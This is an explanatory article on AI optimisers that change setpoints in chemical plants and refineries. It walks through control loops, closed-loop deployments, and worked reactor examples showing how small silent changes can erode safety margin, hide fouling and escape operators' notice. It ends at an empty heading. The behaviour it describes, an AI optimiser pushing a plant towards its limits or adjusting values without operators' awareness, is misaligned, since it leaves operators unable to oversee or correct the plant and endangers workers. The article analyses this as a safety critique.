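# Silent setpoint changes by AI optimisers in industrial control, and why operators may not see them

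## How an AI optimiser comes to change a plant's settings

Refineries, chemical plants, gas-treatment works and power stations run under automatic control. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and controllers move valves, pumps and burners to hold each at a chosen value. For most of the industry's history, engineers set these values in written procedures and control-room operators adjusted them as conditions changed. Software now does part of this work. An AI optimiser calculates which values would yield more product, use less energy or reduce wear on a machine, and in some plants it sends those values straight to the controllers without anyone approving each change.

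This practice raises two concerns. The first is that a long series of small changes, each permitted, can bring a plant closer to a dangerous condition or hide a growing fault. The second is that operators may not find out in time, because no alarm sounds and the changes leave little trace on the screens or in the logs. Whether either concern is justified depends on how a control system works, from the individual valve upwards.

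### From the valve upwards

The basic unit of industrial control is the control loop. A sensor measures some quantity of the plant, called the process variable. A controller compares the measurement with the setpoint, the value it has to maintain, and adjusts a valve, pump or heater to reduce the difference. For example, a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat may be cooled by water running through a jacket around it. When the temperature rises above the setpoint, the controller opens the water valve further, and when the temperature falls below it, the controller closes the valve a little.

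Most industrial controllers work out the valve position with a formula of three terms, which give the type its name, PID (proportional, integral, derivative):

u = P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt

Here u is the valve opening, e is the error (for a cooling valve, the measured temperature minus the setpoint), and P, I and D are constants that an engineer tunes for the loop. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the error that has built up over time, and the third to how fast the error is changing. The second term keeps moving the valve as long as any error remains, so in steady running the temperature settles at the setpoint, whether or not that temperature is safe.

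A large plant has thousands of measurements and many control loops. McKinsey's *AI*, an article on processing plants, explains that a single loop controls one measurement and takes no account of neighbouring loops, so two loops can end up "fighting" over the same part of the process. Engineers therefore connect loops. In a cascade, for instance, one controller's output becomes another's setpoint. The reactor's temperature controller then sets the target for a cooling-water flow controller, which moves the valve. Automatic controllers were changing setpoints in this way, many times a minute, long before people talked about AI in control rooms.

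The distributed control system, or DCS, houses all these controllers and connects them to the operators' screens. For each loop, a screen typically shows the process variable, the setpoint, the valve position and the controller's mode. The DCS also raises alarms to alert operators to abnormal conditions that require a timely response.

The plant also has a protection system that is separate from the DCS, with its own sensors, logic and usually its own shut-off valves. This system shuts the equipment down, or "trips" it, if a temperature or pressure crosses a fixed limit, regardless of the setpoint. In a properly built plant, the optimiser cannot write to the protection system. The optimiser sits above the ordinary controllers and sends them targets.

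### Three kinds of optimiser

The oldest kind pairs real-time optimisation with model predictive control. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard form of the upper layer, real-time optimisation. The program looks for the inputs u that minimise an economic cost J(u, d), where d stands for disturbances such as a change in the feed, subject to a model of the plant, y = F(u, d), and limits φ(u, d) ≤ 0. The solution gives the best values y* for the plant's measured outputs, which the program passes down as setpoints. Because the model describes the plant in steady state, the program usually has to wait for the plant to settle before it calculates again.

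Model predictive control adjusts the plant in the time between. It uses a model of how the plant changes over time to predict the next stretch of operation, then picks the series of adjustments that keeps within the limits at the lowest cost. It carries out only the first adjustment and repeats the process at the next interval. It belongs to a wider family of methods called advanced process control. These controllers can bring large gains, but their performance declines over time. McKinsey reports that in some cases plants keep fewer than 10 per cent of their installed advanced controllers active and maintained. Imubit, which sells AI optimisers as a replacement, blames models that become inaccurate as feeds change and heat exchangers foul, after which operators lose confidence and override the controller. Imubit has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the explanation is consistent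 with McKinsey's figure.

That replacement is of the second kind, a learned model. It uses a neural network fitted to plant data or simulations instead of equations that an engineer writes and retunes. Many such systems use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and shifts towards actions that score higher. Most of the training takes place in simulation, because no plant manager would allow much trial and error on a live unit. The refining magazine PTQ (2025) describes a controller trained on hundreds of thousands of simulated runs, some drawn from the plant's recorded history and some hypothetical. Engineers then connect a copy to the site's advanced process control or DCS and keep it isolated from the cloud system that trained it.

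Zhuo and colleagues tested a learned controller on a simulated stirred reactor whose feed temperature varied at random. The score penalised valve opening and any deviation in the reactant's concentration from its target, but had no term for how close the reactor's temperature was to a limit. Over the last 10,000 steps, the reinforcement-learning version averaged −0.84, an earlier learned method −0.90 and conventional real-time optimisation −3.23 (closer to zero is better). The comparison with conventional optimisation favours the learned methods, because the conventional scheme had to keep the same jacket-temperature setpoint throughout, calculated for a single feed temperature.

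In that controller, the network takes the reactor and jacket temperatures and computes a valve opening. An ordinary controller below it then holds the difference between the actual and computed openings at a setpoint of zero, which never changes. An operator who watched only for setpoint changes would find none, even as the valve moved and changed the reactor's temperature. This is a simulation, and a plant could well display the network's output too, but the example is a reason to refer to changes to "a setpoint or other parameter" and not to setpoints alone.

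The third kind comes from predictive maintenance. A model forecasts wear, fouling or failure, and the plant changes load, speed or firing to spare the equipment. Such a model might slow a compressor whose bearings are running hot. The nearest published example is a refinery furnace whose tubes fouled unevenly. PTQ (2026) reports that software forecast the fouling and recommended unequal flows through the tube passes, and operators adjusted the flows and firing accordingly. The site recorded about 33 per cent less furnace-related downtime. It also raised conversion (the share of feed that the unit turns into product), so it used the forecast partly to run the equipment harder. Nothing technical prevents such a model from making the changes itself, but this case is not evidence that any model does.

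### The path of a single write

Suppose an optimiser above the reactor loop has calculated that the temperature should be slightly higher. Yokogawa's design runs this calculation on a dedicated computer, the Control AI Station. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) places the station at "Level 2.5/3" of the plant's automation architecture, above the controllers and operator screens and at about the same level as the systems that manage the site's production. The station exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a family of standard protocols that lets industrial products from different makers read and write one another's values.

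The optimiser first reads the current measurements over this connection, then runs its model to calculate a new target. A well-built installation then checks the target against limits that engineers have configured, such as the highest and lowest permitted values and the largest permitted step. Imubit says its software must respect hard limits, ramp rates and interlocks, and that changes should keep to a pace that operators recognise as stable and intentional. This practice is sensible, but it favours small, smooth steps, which are the hardest to notice.

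Next the optimiser writes the number into the setpoint field of the temperature controller. The effect depends on the controller's mode. In manual mode, the operator positions the valve and the setpoint has no effect. In automatic mode, the controller uses the setpoint that the operator has typed in. The controller takes its setpoint from another program only in a third mode, which makers label remote, cascade or remote cascade. An operator normally selects this mode when the optimiser goes into service. That selection permits every later write, without the operator approving individual values, until somebody takes the loop out of remote mode or a fault forces it out.

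The new setpoint differs slightly from the measured temperature, so the PID controller changes its output. In a cascade, this output becomes the new setpoint for the cooling-water flow controller, which closes the valve slightly. Less water flows through the jacket, and the reactor warms until it reaches the target temperature. In some installations, the optimiser bypasses the PID controller and sets the valve position directly. The screen then shows the valve's new position but no new setpoint.

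### Who makes the change: two plants

In advisory mode, the optimiser displays a recommended setpoint, which an operator accepts, alters or rejects. Engineers often call this "open loop" because a person has to act on the recommendation. In closed-loop mode, the optimiser writes the setpoint to the control system itself. Imubit argues for closed-loop mode on the grounds that a recommendation loses value the longer it waits for someone to act on it. The company still advises plants to begin in advisory mode and switch when the operating team is ready. Its count of more than 90 successful deployments does not separate plants where the software writes setpoints from those where it only recommends them.

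Evonik Oxeno, the part of the German chemical company Evonik that makes products from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses AI to advise its operators. In November 2026 it announced that AI-based models were in use at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, engineers ran more than a million simulations of the process and trained fast "grey-box" models on the results. These models combine learned patterns with known thermodynamics and reaction kinetics. They can find an efficient operating point in seconds, where the full simulation may take hours. For the column that separates 1-butene from similar molecules, the result appears on a dashboard, and Evonik says in its own magazine that the operator makes the final decision.

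Evonik claims a saving of about 6 per cent in steam. In Chemical Processing, which cites a paper by Evonik's researchers, the figure refers to daily steam consumption, while in Evonik's own account it refers to specific consumption, or steam per unit of product. The fall followed the dashboard's introduction in late 2024, but that does not prove the dashboard caused all of it. Evonik also claims a cut of more than 8.8 per cent in carbon dioxide emissions and sees potential for long-term savings of 9 to 18 per cent. It says the savings come from reducing the margin that operators traditionally kept on such columns to protect product quality. The margin uses extra energy, and the models show how much of it the plant can do without. This margin protects a product specification, but the same logic applies to margins that protect people.

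Evonik Oxeno may move beyond advisory mode. Chemical Processing reports that a way to send the models' results to the control systems automatically is under development. Evonik is more cautious in Singapore, where it started a separate pilot with Imubit in April (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). The pilot gives operators and engineers estimates of catalyst life and answers to "what-if" questions. It is open-loop only, and any later deployment depends on a review of the results and on Evonik's safety procedures.

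Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia has gone further. Its acid gas removal unit uses an amine solution to remove carbon dioxide and highly toxic hydrogen sulphide from natural gas, then regenerates the solution with steam. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese maker of the plant's control system, announced in October that several AI agents now "directly and autonomously control" this operation. The agents run FKDPP, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. In Control Global's *AI algorithm helps optimize AGR, and save amine, steam and power*, a Yokogawa architect said that generative AI is not yet used for closed-loop control.

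Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, assessed their reliability there, and brought them into service in three phases, section by section. Engineer Live's *AI agency* adds that the plant's safety and interlock functions remained intact beneath the agents. The two companies claim that the plant uses 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less power, that the process is steadier, and that operators intervene manually far less often. They describe these results as initial, pending a detailed evaluation, and none of these accounts includes independent confirmation.

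Fadhili is clearly a closed-loop installation. It is less clear whether the agents write setpoints or valve positions, because "directly control" fits both and none of the three accounts specifies which. The algorithm has reportedly done both. Kanokogi, one of its inventors, describes an early test on a simulated vinyl acetate plant in which the program operated four valves using readings from nine sensors. Donepudi and colleagues report that the AI handled "setpoint adjustments" without operator intervention during a trial of 35 consecutive days at a distillation column run by the Japanese company ENEOS. They also report that the column's steam use fell by roughly 40 per cent, but they all work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, so this figure too comes from the supplier.

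The earliest uses of these agents carried little risk. Kanokogi's team first used the algorithm in 2020 on the air conditioning of a Yokogawa semiconductor plant, where it cut gas use by 3.6 per cent, and Google also began with cooling, in its data centres. Yokogawa (2023) presented the technology as a way to control the parts of a plant that neither PID nor advanced process control could manage, where operators had to judge conditions and enter values by hand. At ENEOS and Fadhili, the software has taken over decisions that operators used to make.

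It is hard to say how common this is. *AI in chemical engineering* (2026), a review article, describes reinforcement learning as a complement to model predictive control and places autonomous operations largely at the research stage. The Fadhili case does not contradict this, since it involves one unit of one plant and is under evaluation. Suppliers are preparing for more autonomy. Yokogawa, for example, describes the 2025 release of its control system as a first step towards autonomous operations, in which the system acts in place of the operator.

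### What counts as a silent adjustment

A silent adjustment is a change that a machine makes to a setpoint or other parameter without an alarm or anything else bringing it to the operator's attention. The term does not imply secrecy or error. Most silent adjustments are harmless. For example, the flow setpoint inside a cascade changes continually, and an operator who received a message each time would soon stop reading messages. Problems can arise when the changes add up in one direction or compensate for something that is breaking.

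Other events can look the same in a control room but call for different responses. In a cyberattack, an intruder changes values without authority and may also falsify what the screens display. An optimiser is authorised to change values, and anyone who looks can see the true setpoint. A faulty sensor gives a wrong reading, whereas after a silent adjustment the temperature on the screen is correct but has changed. An operator may bring the plant to exactly the same temperature, but then at least one person knows of the change and can explain it to the next shift. A recommendation that an operator accepts in advisory mode counts as the operator's own change, even if the operator accepted it without much thought, so Evonik Oxeno's dashboard, as the company describes it, cannot make silent adjustments. The agents at Fadhili could, but whether they do depends on what the operators there see when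 a value changes, which the published accounts do not describe.

In this invented example, the cooled reactor from the start of this section has a temperature setpoint of 100 °C. Its high-temperature alarm sounds at 106 °C, and a separate protection system trips the reactor at 110 °C. An optimiser runs in closed-loop mode above the temperature controller, which is in remote mode. The optimiser is set to increase yield, which in this example rises with temperature. Every 15 minutes it raises the setpoint by 0.05 °C, until the setpoint reaches 103 °C.

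The 3 °C move takes 60 writes and 15 hours. After each write, the controller accepts the new value, the cooling valve closes very slightly, and the temperature rises slowly to the new target. If the first write comes at 6:15 pm, the sixtieth comes at 9:00 the next morning. Nobody has typed a number or acknowledged an alarm in that time. The reactor is now running at 103 °C, while the alarm and the trip are still set at 106 °C and 110 °C.

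## How an optimiser uses up safety margin

A safety margin is the distance between the present operating point and the point at which harm or a trip occurs. At 103 °C, the illustrative reactor runs 3 °C closer to both its alarm and its trip than it did the evening before, so its margin to the trip has fallen from 10 °C to 7 °C. Engineers also express a margin in time, as the minutes that would pass between a failure and the trip. This is often more useful, because an operator needs time to work out what has failed and respond.

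A limit is a value that the plant should not cross, such as the highest temperature a vessel can withstand. The margin is the difference between the operating point and a limit or trip setting. Limits and trip settings stay where engineers put them, so the margin changes whenever the operating point moves. An auditor who compared the reactor's alarm and trip settings with the design documents would find them correct whether the reactor was running at 100 °C or 103 °C.

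### Why the most profitable setting usually lies at a limit

Because the reactor's yield keeps rising with temperature, the optimiser raises the temperature until it reaches a limit. If side reactions made the yield peak at 98 °C, inside the permitted range, the optimiser would settle there instead of continuing towards the alarm.

According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the steady-state economic optimum of a chemical plant "generally lies at the intersection of constraints", where the plant runs at several of its limits at once. For example, a reactor might be at its highest permitted temperature with its cooling valve already fully open, leaving no spare cooling to counter a further rise.

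No controller can hold a temperature exactly at a limit. The temperature fluctuates around the setpoint, and if the setpoint were on the limit, the temperature would spend about half its time on the wrong side. Magbool Jan and Narasimhan (2024) make the same point about plants in general: at the constrained optimum, disturbances and measurement errors will often cause violations. Engineers therefore keep a gap, the back-off, between the setpoint and the limit. A common rule for its size is:

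back-off = k × σ

setpoint = limit − k × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the temperature, a measure of how widely it fluctuates, and k is the number of standard deviations the engineers want as a safety margin. If the fluctuations follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and k is 3, the temperature exceeds the limit about 0.13 per cent of the time, or roughly two minutes a day.

Back-off costs money because the plant gives up the profit it could have made by running nearer the limit. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* describes a design method for finding the control structure that minimises this loss. Because this kind of calculation counts the margin as a cost, the engineer tries to keep only as much of it as the fluctuations require.

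In the formula, if better control reduces σ, the setpoint can move towards the limit while k stays the same. Control Global's *Where to Find Payback for Advanced Control* gives the example of a controller that halves the standard deviation. Siemens' *APC*, a brochure on advanced process control, calls the practice "constraint pushing" and says it works "without the risk of violating these constraints". Richard McCormick, a systems integrator whom Hebert (2012) interviewed for *Under the Hood with MPC*, was more candid about where the gain comes from. He said that operators keep a "safety cushion" whose size depends on their knowledge and experience, and that model predictive control removes it.

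The practice is much older than AI optimisers, but the newer products apply it more often. In PTQ (2025), an engineer at Imubit describes conventional advanced control as a way of "safely pushing closer to operating constraints" and recommends adding closed-loop AI, which updates the plant's targets continuously as market conditions change. The plant may then use up a little more margin whenever prices make it worthwhile, without anyone deciding each time how much to keep.

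Researchers have also applied back-offs to learned controllers. *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) tightens each limit by a back-off during training, so that the program learns to stay within a smaller range than the true one. A larger back-off protects the limit better but reduces performance, so the method looks for the smallest one that keeps the probability of violations below a chosen level. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) selects a predictive controller's back-offs by a similar test, which gives a probabilistic bound on how well the controller respects the limits. Both methods are more careful than a rule of thumb, but by design neither leaves extra margin for events outside the test.

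### What 3 °C costs in minutes

Suppose the reactor's temperature originally had a standard deviation of 2 °C. The engineers treated the alarm at 106 °C as the limit and set k at 3, which put the setpoint at 106 − 3 × 2 = 100 °C. Better control then halves the standard deviation to 1 °C, and the same formula gives 106 − 3 × 1 = 103 °C. The alarm is still three standard deviations away, so by the engineers' measure the safety margin has not shrunk.

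Now the cooling fails, and the temperature climbs by 0.5 °C a minute. The time to the trip is the distance divided by the rate:

from 100 °C: (110 − 100) ÷ 0.5 = 20 minutes

from 103 °C: (110 − 103) ÷ 0.5 = 14 minutes

All 6 lost minutes come from the period before the alarm, which now sounds after 6 minutes instead of 12. An operator who reacts only to the alarm still has 8 minutes before the trip, but one who watches the trend has half as long to spot the rise early.

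This comparison understates the margin lost at the new setpoint, because a hotter reaction usually gives off heat faster. If the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C, the reactor produces about 23 per cent more heat at 103 °C than at 100 °C. The effect on the temperature can be proportionally larger when the cooling only partly fails. Suppose the reactor produces 100 units of heat at 100 °C and the damaged cooling system can still remove 43. At 103 °C the surplus grows from 57 units to 80, an increase of 40 per cent, and the temperature climbs by 0.7 °C a minute instead of 0.5. The alarm sounds after 4.3 minutes, and the time from alarm to trip falls from 8 minutes to 5.7. The reactor therefore reaches its trip in 10 minutes, half the original time, although the new setpoint used up less than a third of the original temperature margin.

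An operator who needed seven minutes after the alarm to restore the cooling would have succeeded at the old setpoint and would fail at the new one. The trip would then shut the reactor down, as it should. But the plant would be relying on its protection system in a situation that an operator could previously have handled. (A real runaway also accelerates as it heats up, so a straight line overstates all of these times.)

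The back-off formula does not account for any of this. Engineers measure σ during normal operation, when the cooling works, and a smaller σ does not slow the temperature rise after a failure.

### Errors that favour the riskier setting

The margin may also be smaller than the optimiser's model predicts, and this can happen even if the model is right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment, because that estimate is likely to err on the favourable side. In the paper's simplest example, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is the expected disappointment.

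The same arithmetic applies to a safety limit. Three combinations of feed rate and pressure might all bring the reactor to the same peak temperature. If the model predicts each peak with an independent error of about 1 °C, an optimiser that chooses the combination with the lowest predicted peak will underestimate the true peak by 0.85 °C on average. That is more than a quarter of the reactor's 3 °C back-off.

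The size of the optimiser's curse depends on the options being compared. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some faulty simulation results but kept the finding that the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. Errors also need to differ between options. Two setpoints 0.05 °C apart will have almost the same model error, so the curse has little effect on a single small step. It has a much larger effect when an optimiser searches through thousands of combinations of a dozen variables. Smith and Winkler recommend using a Bayesian correction to adjust the estimates before comparing them.

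Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, measured how well a margin covers the points an optimiser chooses. They used conformal prediction, a standard technique that checks a model's errors on randomly chosen inputs and adds a margin wide enough to cover a given share of them. A margin that covered about 90 per cent of random inputs covered as few as 17 per cent of the points the optimiser chose.

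Their proof uses a simple case in which two quantities, u and v, each range from 0 to 1. The true rule is that u + v must not exceed 1, but the model has learned only that v must not exceed 1, so its error at any point equals u. A margin of 0.9 covers the error wherever u is at most 0.9, which is 90 per cent of the square of possible values. The margin limits v to 0.1. The optimiser pushes v to that limit, and prices determine whether it sets u to 0 or 1. Every choice at u = 0 is safe, but every choice at u = 1 breaks the true rule because u + v is then 1.1. The share of choices that break the rule can therefore be anything from none to all, depending only on prices.

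The 17 per cent is the worst result in a set of simulated problems, and in the reactor problem that the paper describes, the danger was too little production, not too much heat. The figure therefore does not estimate the risk at any plant. It does show that a model's accuracy on typical data is a poor guide to its accuracy in the operating conditions the optimiser chooses. To correct for this, Thind and colleagues calibrate the margin on a sample of the optimiser's own choices, checked beforehand in a simulator. Every margin certified in this way stayed within its target on new problems. The guarantee assumes that later objectives resemble those in the sample, so an unusual swing in prices could fall outside it.

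The same effect occurs in engineering design. *Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (2026), a study of power-electronics modules, found that the optimisers exploited a learned model's errors at the edges of the permitted range, though it describes this finding as only indicative for one of its stress measures. Two rounds of extra simulation at the points the optimisers had chosen removed most of the error in the best compromise designs. Designers can check such points before anything is built, but a plant without a good simulator checks them by running there.

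### When the plant no longer matches the model

A model may be accurate when engineers install it and become wrong later. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* lists mismatch between model and plant among the common faults of predictive controllers, along with sticky valves and malfunctioning analysers. Sharpe and Rezabek explain in *Embedded APC tools reduce costs of the technology* that any process change that significantly alters how the plant responds requires further work on the controller. Koelemij (2026) warns in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* that engineers cannot assume an AI system remains valid because somebody validated it once.

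This kind of drift can affect the reactor in two ways. A new batch of catalyst might make the temperature fluctuate more, raising σ from 1 °C to 1.5 °C. The 3 °C back-off would then cover only two standard deviations, and the temperature would spend about 33 minutes a day above the alarm setting, which the operators would soon notice. Alternatively, the new catalyst might leave the fluctuations unchanged but make the temperature climb faster after a cooling failure. The daily record would then look the same as before, and the operators would not discover that they had less time to respond until the cooling failed.

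Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, tested how well learned controllers work in unfamiliar conditions. They trained neural networks to imitate a predictive controller on a simulated nuclear reactor that adjusts its output to electricity demand. The balance of power between the two halves of the core had to stay within 5 percentage points of a reference value. A run passed only if the controller stayed within this limit at every step for 48 hours. The predictive controller passed every run in both test sets because the researchers had kept only runs it could complete.

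On 500 runs that resembled the training data, the networks passed between 94 and 97 per cent, depending on their design. On 175 runs with abrupt reversals in the planned power level, which were absent from the training data, they passed only 10 to 26 per cent. The researchers then added a check that simulated each proposed series of actions and used the original controller instead if the simulation exceeded the limit. With the check, the pass rate rose to at least 99.8 per cent on familiar runs and about 98.5 per cent on unfamiliar ones. The check depends on an accurate simulation, so it works much better for new demands on a known plant than it would for changes to the plant itself.

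Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap when they tested eight algorithms designed for safety on a diabetes simulator. Controllers that met the safety requirements in training often broke them on new patients. A filter that blocked unsafe actions improved the results here too. A new feedstock poses a similar problem for a plant's controller.

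### Hazards missing from the objective

An optimiser with an accurate model can also use up margin if nobody included the relevant hazard in its calculation. The reactor's optimiser maximises yield within a temperature limit. Its calculation has no term for the time between a cooling failure and the trip, so it shortens that time by six or even ten minutes without lowering its score.

The score used to train Zhuo and colleagues' controller also contains no temperature limit. They let the controller go on learning after they reduced the simulated reactor's volume from 7.08 to 6.90 cubic metres, and concluded that it could "be safely fine-tuned online" because its score improved. But a better score doesn't show that the reactor's temperature stayed within safe limits.

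Including the hazard is no guarantee either, because the designer must also decide how heavily to weigh it. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated house with a heat pump. The controllers had to save energy and were penalised for letting the rooms get too cold or too warm. When the penalty was very small, they did not heat the house at all, because the energy saved outweighed the penalty.

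Koelemij writes that in industrial control, small changes that each look plausible can together reduce the margin to hazardous operation. He is mainly concerned with an optimiser that an attacker has manipulated, but he also warns that even without an attacker, a well-designed system creates risk if its objective conflicts with safe operation.

### How often learned controllers break their limits

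Designers usually try to prevent violations by writing limits into the training. In the standard framework, the program maximises its reward while keeping the expected total of violations below a threshold. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out that this guarantee is only statistical, because it limits the average over many runs but does not rule out a violation in any one of them. That may be good enough for room comfort, but in a reactor that can run away, a single violation may be enough to cause an accident.

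The experiment closest to the illustrative reactor is in Brandner and Lucia's *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025). They simulated an industrial polymerisation reactor, which makes its product in batches under several strict limits. They first trained 288 programs to control the feed and cooling directly, with heavy penalties for breaking a limit. Only 58 of them finished all 50 test batches within the time allowed, and only two of those broke a limit in fewer than 5 per cent of the recorded states. The best program broke a limit in 1.54 per cent of states and was slower than a fixed recipe that engineers might write by hand.

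Brandner and Lucia then gave the learning program a narrower job: choosing the temperature setpoints, feed rates and controller constants within an ordinary operating recipe, while PID controllers did the rest. The best program for each of three objectives broke no limits in the test batches, and all three finished more than an hour sooner on average than the fixed recipe. This is encouraging for optimisers that write setpoints, the usual arrangement in a plant. But the result comes from 50 simulated starting conditions, and a batch that breaks no limits may still run closer to them than before. Brandner and Lucia counted violations but did not report how close the batches came to the limits.

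Liebeskind and colleagues tested controllers that treated the comfort bounds as hard constraints, and every controller broke them. Some violations were unavoidable because a test could begin with the house outside the bounds and the heat pump could not cool it. The controllers therefore had to use a very large penalty instead of a true prohibition. When a supplier says that its software respects hard limits, an engineer should ask whether the software forbids violations or only penalises them, and what it does when no permitted action exists.

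### The case that steadier control is safer

Control engineers can reasonably reply that much of the danger in an ordinary plant comes from fluctuation and clumsy adjustment, and that a good optimiser reduces both. If it also works inside hard limits, the plant should cross those limits less often than it did under human operators, even with a setpoint closer to them.

Liebeskind and colleagues' results support this. They measured violations in kelvin-hours, where one unit is one degree outside the house's temperature bounds for one hour. Over an average two-week test, the conventional PI controller accumulated 59.1 kelvin-hours. The predictive controller with hard constraints only accumulated 4.3 and used 8 per cent less energy. The comparison somewhat favours the predictive controller, because it received perfect forecasts and the PI controller had none.

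Learning can also create margin. In an example from the software package *MPC4RL* (2025), a controller at first ran at its limit and violated it. After about 20 rounds of training with penalties, it learned to keep a back-off slightly larger than the average disturbance. *Probabilistically safe and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (2025) compared a learned controller with built-in safety constraints to a conventional one that planned further ahead, and found that both violated their limits at a rate of about 0.1 per cent. So a learned controller need not be worse than a conventional one if its designers build in the limits and the disturbances resemble those in training.

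Whether the reply holds for the illustrative reactor depends on how the plant uses the steadier temperature. The table gives the distance to the alarm and the trip in standard deviations, and the time to the trip if the temperature rises 0.5 °C a minute.

| Setpoint | Standard deviation | Distance to alarm | Distance to trip | Time to trip after cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 2 °C | 3 σ | 5 σ | 20 min |
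| 100 °C | 1 °C | 6 σ | 10 σ | 20 min |
| 101.5 °C | 1 °C | 4.5 σ | 8.5 σ | 17 min |
| 103 °C | 1 °C | 3 σ | 7 σ | 14 min |
| 103 °C | 2 °C | 1.5 σ | 3.5 σ | 14 min |

The engineers are right that ordinary fluctuation is less likely to trip the reactor with the better controller, even at 103 °C, since the trip is now seven standard deviations away instead of five. Keeping the setpoint at 100 °C with this controller would make the plant safer in every column. Raising it to 101.5 °C would achieve half the available temperature gain and lose three minutes. At 103 °C, the risk from fluctuation is lower than before, but the risk from equipment failure is higher. That may be reasonable where failures are rare and develop slowly, but it is a poor choice where a failure leaves only minutes to act. McCormick himself said that predictive control is not designed for abnormal situations.

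The last row shows what happens if the better controller drops out, or its performance declines, while the setpoint stays at 103 °C. The standard deviation returns to 2 °C, and the temperature exceeds the alarm setting almost 7 per cent of the time. McKinsey's report of plants that let most of their advanced controllers lapse suggests that this is realistic. A clamp that stopped the optimiser at 103 °C would not prevent this, because 103 °C is a permitted value. The plant would have to move the setpoint back towards 100 °C as soon as the control got worse.

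## How steady control hides a developing fault

Masking occurs when a controller's corrections keep the measured temperature steady while the equipment deteriorates. The reactor can stay at 100 °C, 6 °C below its alarm and 10 °C below its trip, while the cooling system loses the capacity needed to keep it there. This differs from the optimiser's setpoint increase, which moved the temperature towards its limits while the equipment stayed healthy.

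This concern long predates AI optimisers. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. A sudden breakdown is fairly easy to identify, but a controller that compensates for a gradual change hides the trend until it is beyond control. She concluded that the automatic system should also monitor the variables for unusual movement. She also thought that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a gradual decline in performance is harder to detect. She therefore did not want designers to copy the way human operators' performance declines gradually under strain, though engineers often praised it.

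### A simple model of masking

The mechanism takes one line of algebra:

y = d + g·u

Here y is the temperature's deviation from its setpoint, and d is the deviation a fault would cause if the cooling valve stayed where it was. The change in valve opening, in percentage points, is u, and g is the temperature change per point. If a fault would warm the reactor by 2 °C and each extra point of opening cools it by 0.5 °C, then d = 2 and g = −0.5. The controller opens the valve by 4 points, so u = 4 and y = 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0.

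A controller that cancels the disturbance completely sets the valve position to u = −d/g, where d is the disturbance to the temperature and g is the temperature change per unit of valve movement. The temperature trend is then flat, and the valve trend is a scaled copy of the fault.

Slow faults are the easiest to mask. After a sudden fault, the temperature jumps before the controller corrects it, which leaves a brief bump on the trend. With a slow fault, a tiny error is enough for the integral term of the PID controller to keep the valve moving. Suppose the valve has to open by 26 points over 90 days, or about 0.012 points an hour, and the integral term moves it by 10 points an hour for each degree of error. The temperature then sits about 0.001 °C above its setpoint, too little to see among ordinary fluctuations of 1 or 2 °C.

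### Fouling in the illustrative reactor

Suppose deposits build up on the wall between the reactor and its cooling jacket. When the wall is clean, the reactor needs 60 per cent of the maximum coolant flow. If the heat removed is proportional to both the flow and the wall's thermal conductance, the required flow is 60 per cent divided by the fraction of that conductance that remains. Once deposits have cut the conductance by 30 per cent, the reactor needs 60 ÷ 0.7, or about 86 per cent of the maximum flow.

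| Loss of heat transfer | Temperature | Coolant demand | Reserve cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 °C | 60% | 40 points |
| 10% | 100 °C | 67% | 33 points |
| 20% | 100 °C | 75% | 25 points |
| 30% | 100 °C | 86% | 14 points |
| 40% | 100 °C | 100% | none |

The reserve shrinks faster as the fouling gets worse. The first 10 per cent uses up 7 points of reserve and the last 10 per cent uses up 14. (Real heat removal usually rises less than proportionally with flow, so demand would climb even faster.) Beyond 40 per cent, the valve cannot open any further and the temperature starts to rise.

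The reserve matters when another fault occurs. If a pump fault removes a third of the maximum coolant flow, 67 per cent remains. The clean reactor needs only 60 per cent and stays at 100 °C. The reactor with 30 per cent fouling needs 86 per cent, so more than a fifth of its heat is not removed and the temperature climbs. Before the pump fault, an operator looking only at the temperature could not have told the two reactors apart.

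Masking can also combine with the loss of margin described earlier. Raising the setpoint from 100 °C to 103 °C makes the reaction produce about 23 per cent more heat. In the clean reactor, coolant demand rises from 60 to about 74 per cent, which leaves a comfortable reserve. In the fouled reactor, it would have to rise to 105 per cent. The valve would be fully open at about 102 °C, before the optimiser reached its highest permitted setpoint. (A hotter reactor also passes heat to the coolant a little more readily, which would delay this point by less than a degree.)

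Engineers who approved 103 °C for a clean reactor would therefore have approved a temperature that the reactor cannot hold once it is fouled. An optimiser that also had a limit on valve opening, as predictive controllers commonly do, would stop in time, but one that maximised yield within a temperature limit alone would continue.

### A maintenance model that slows a pump

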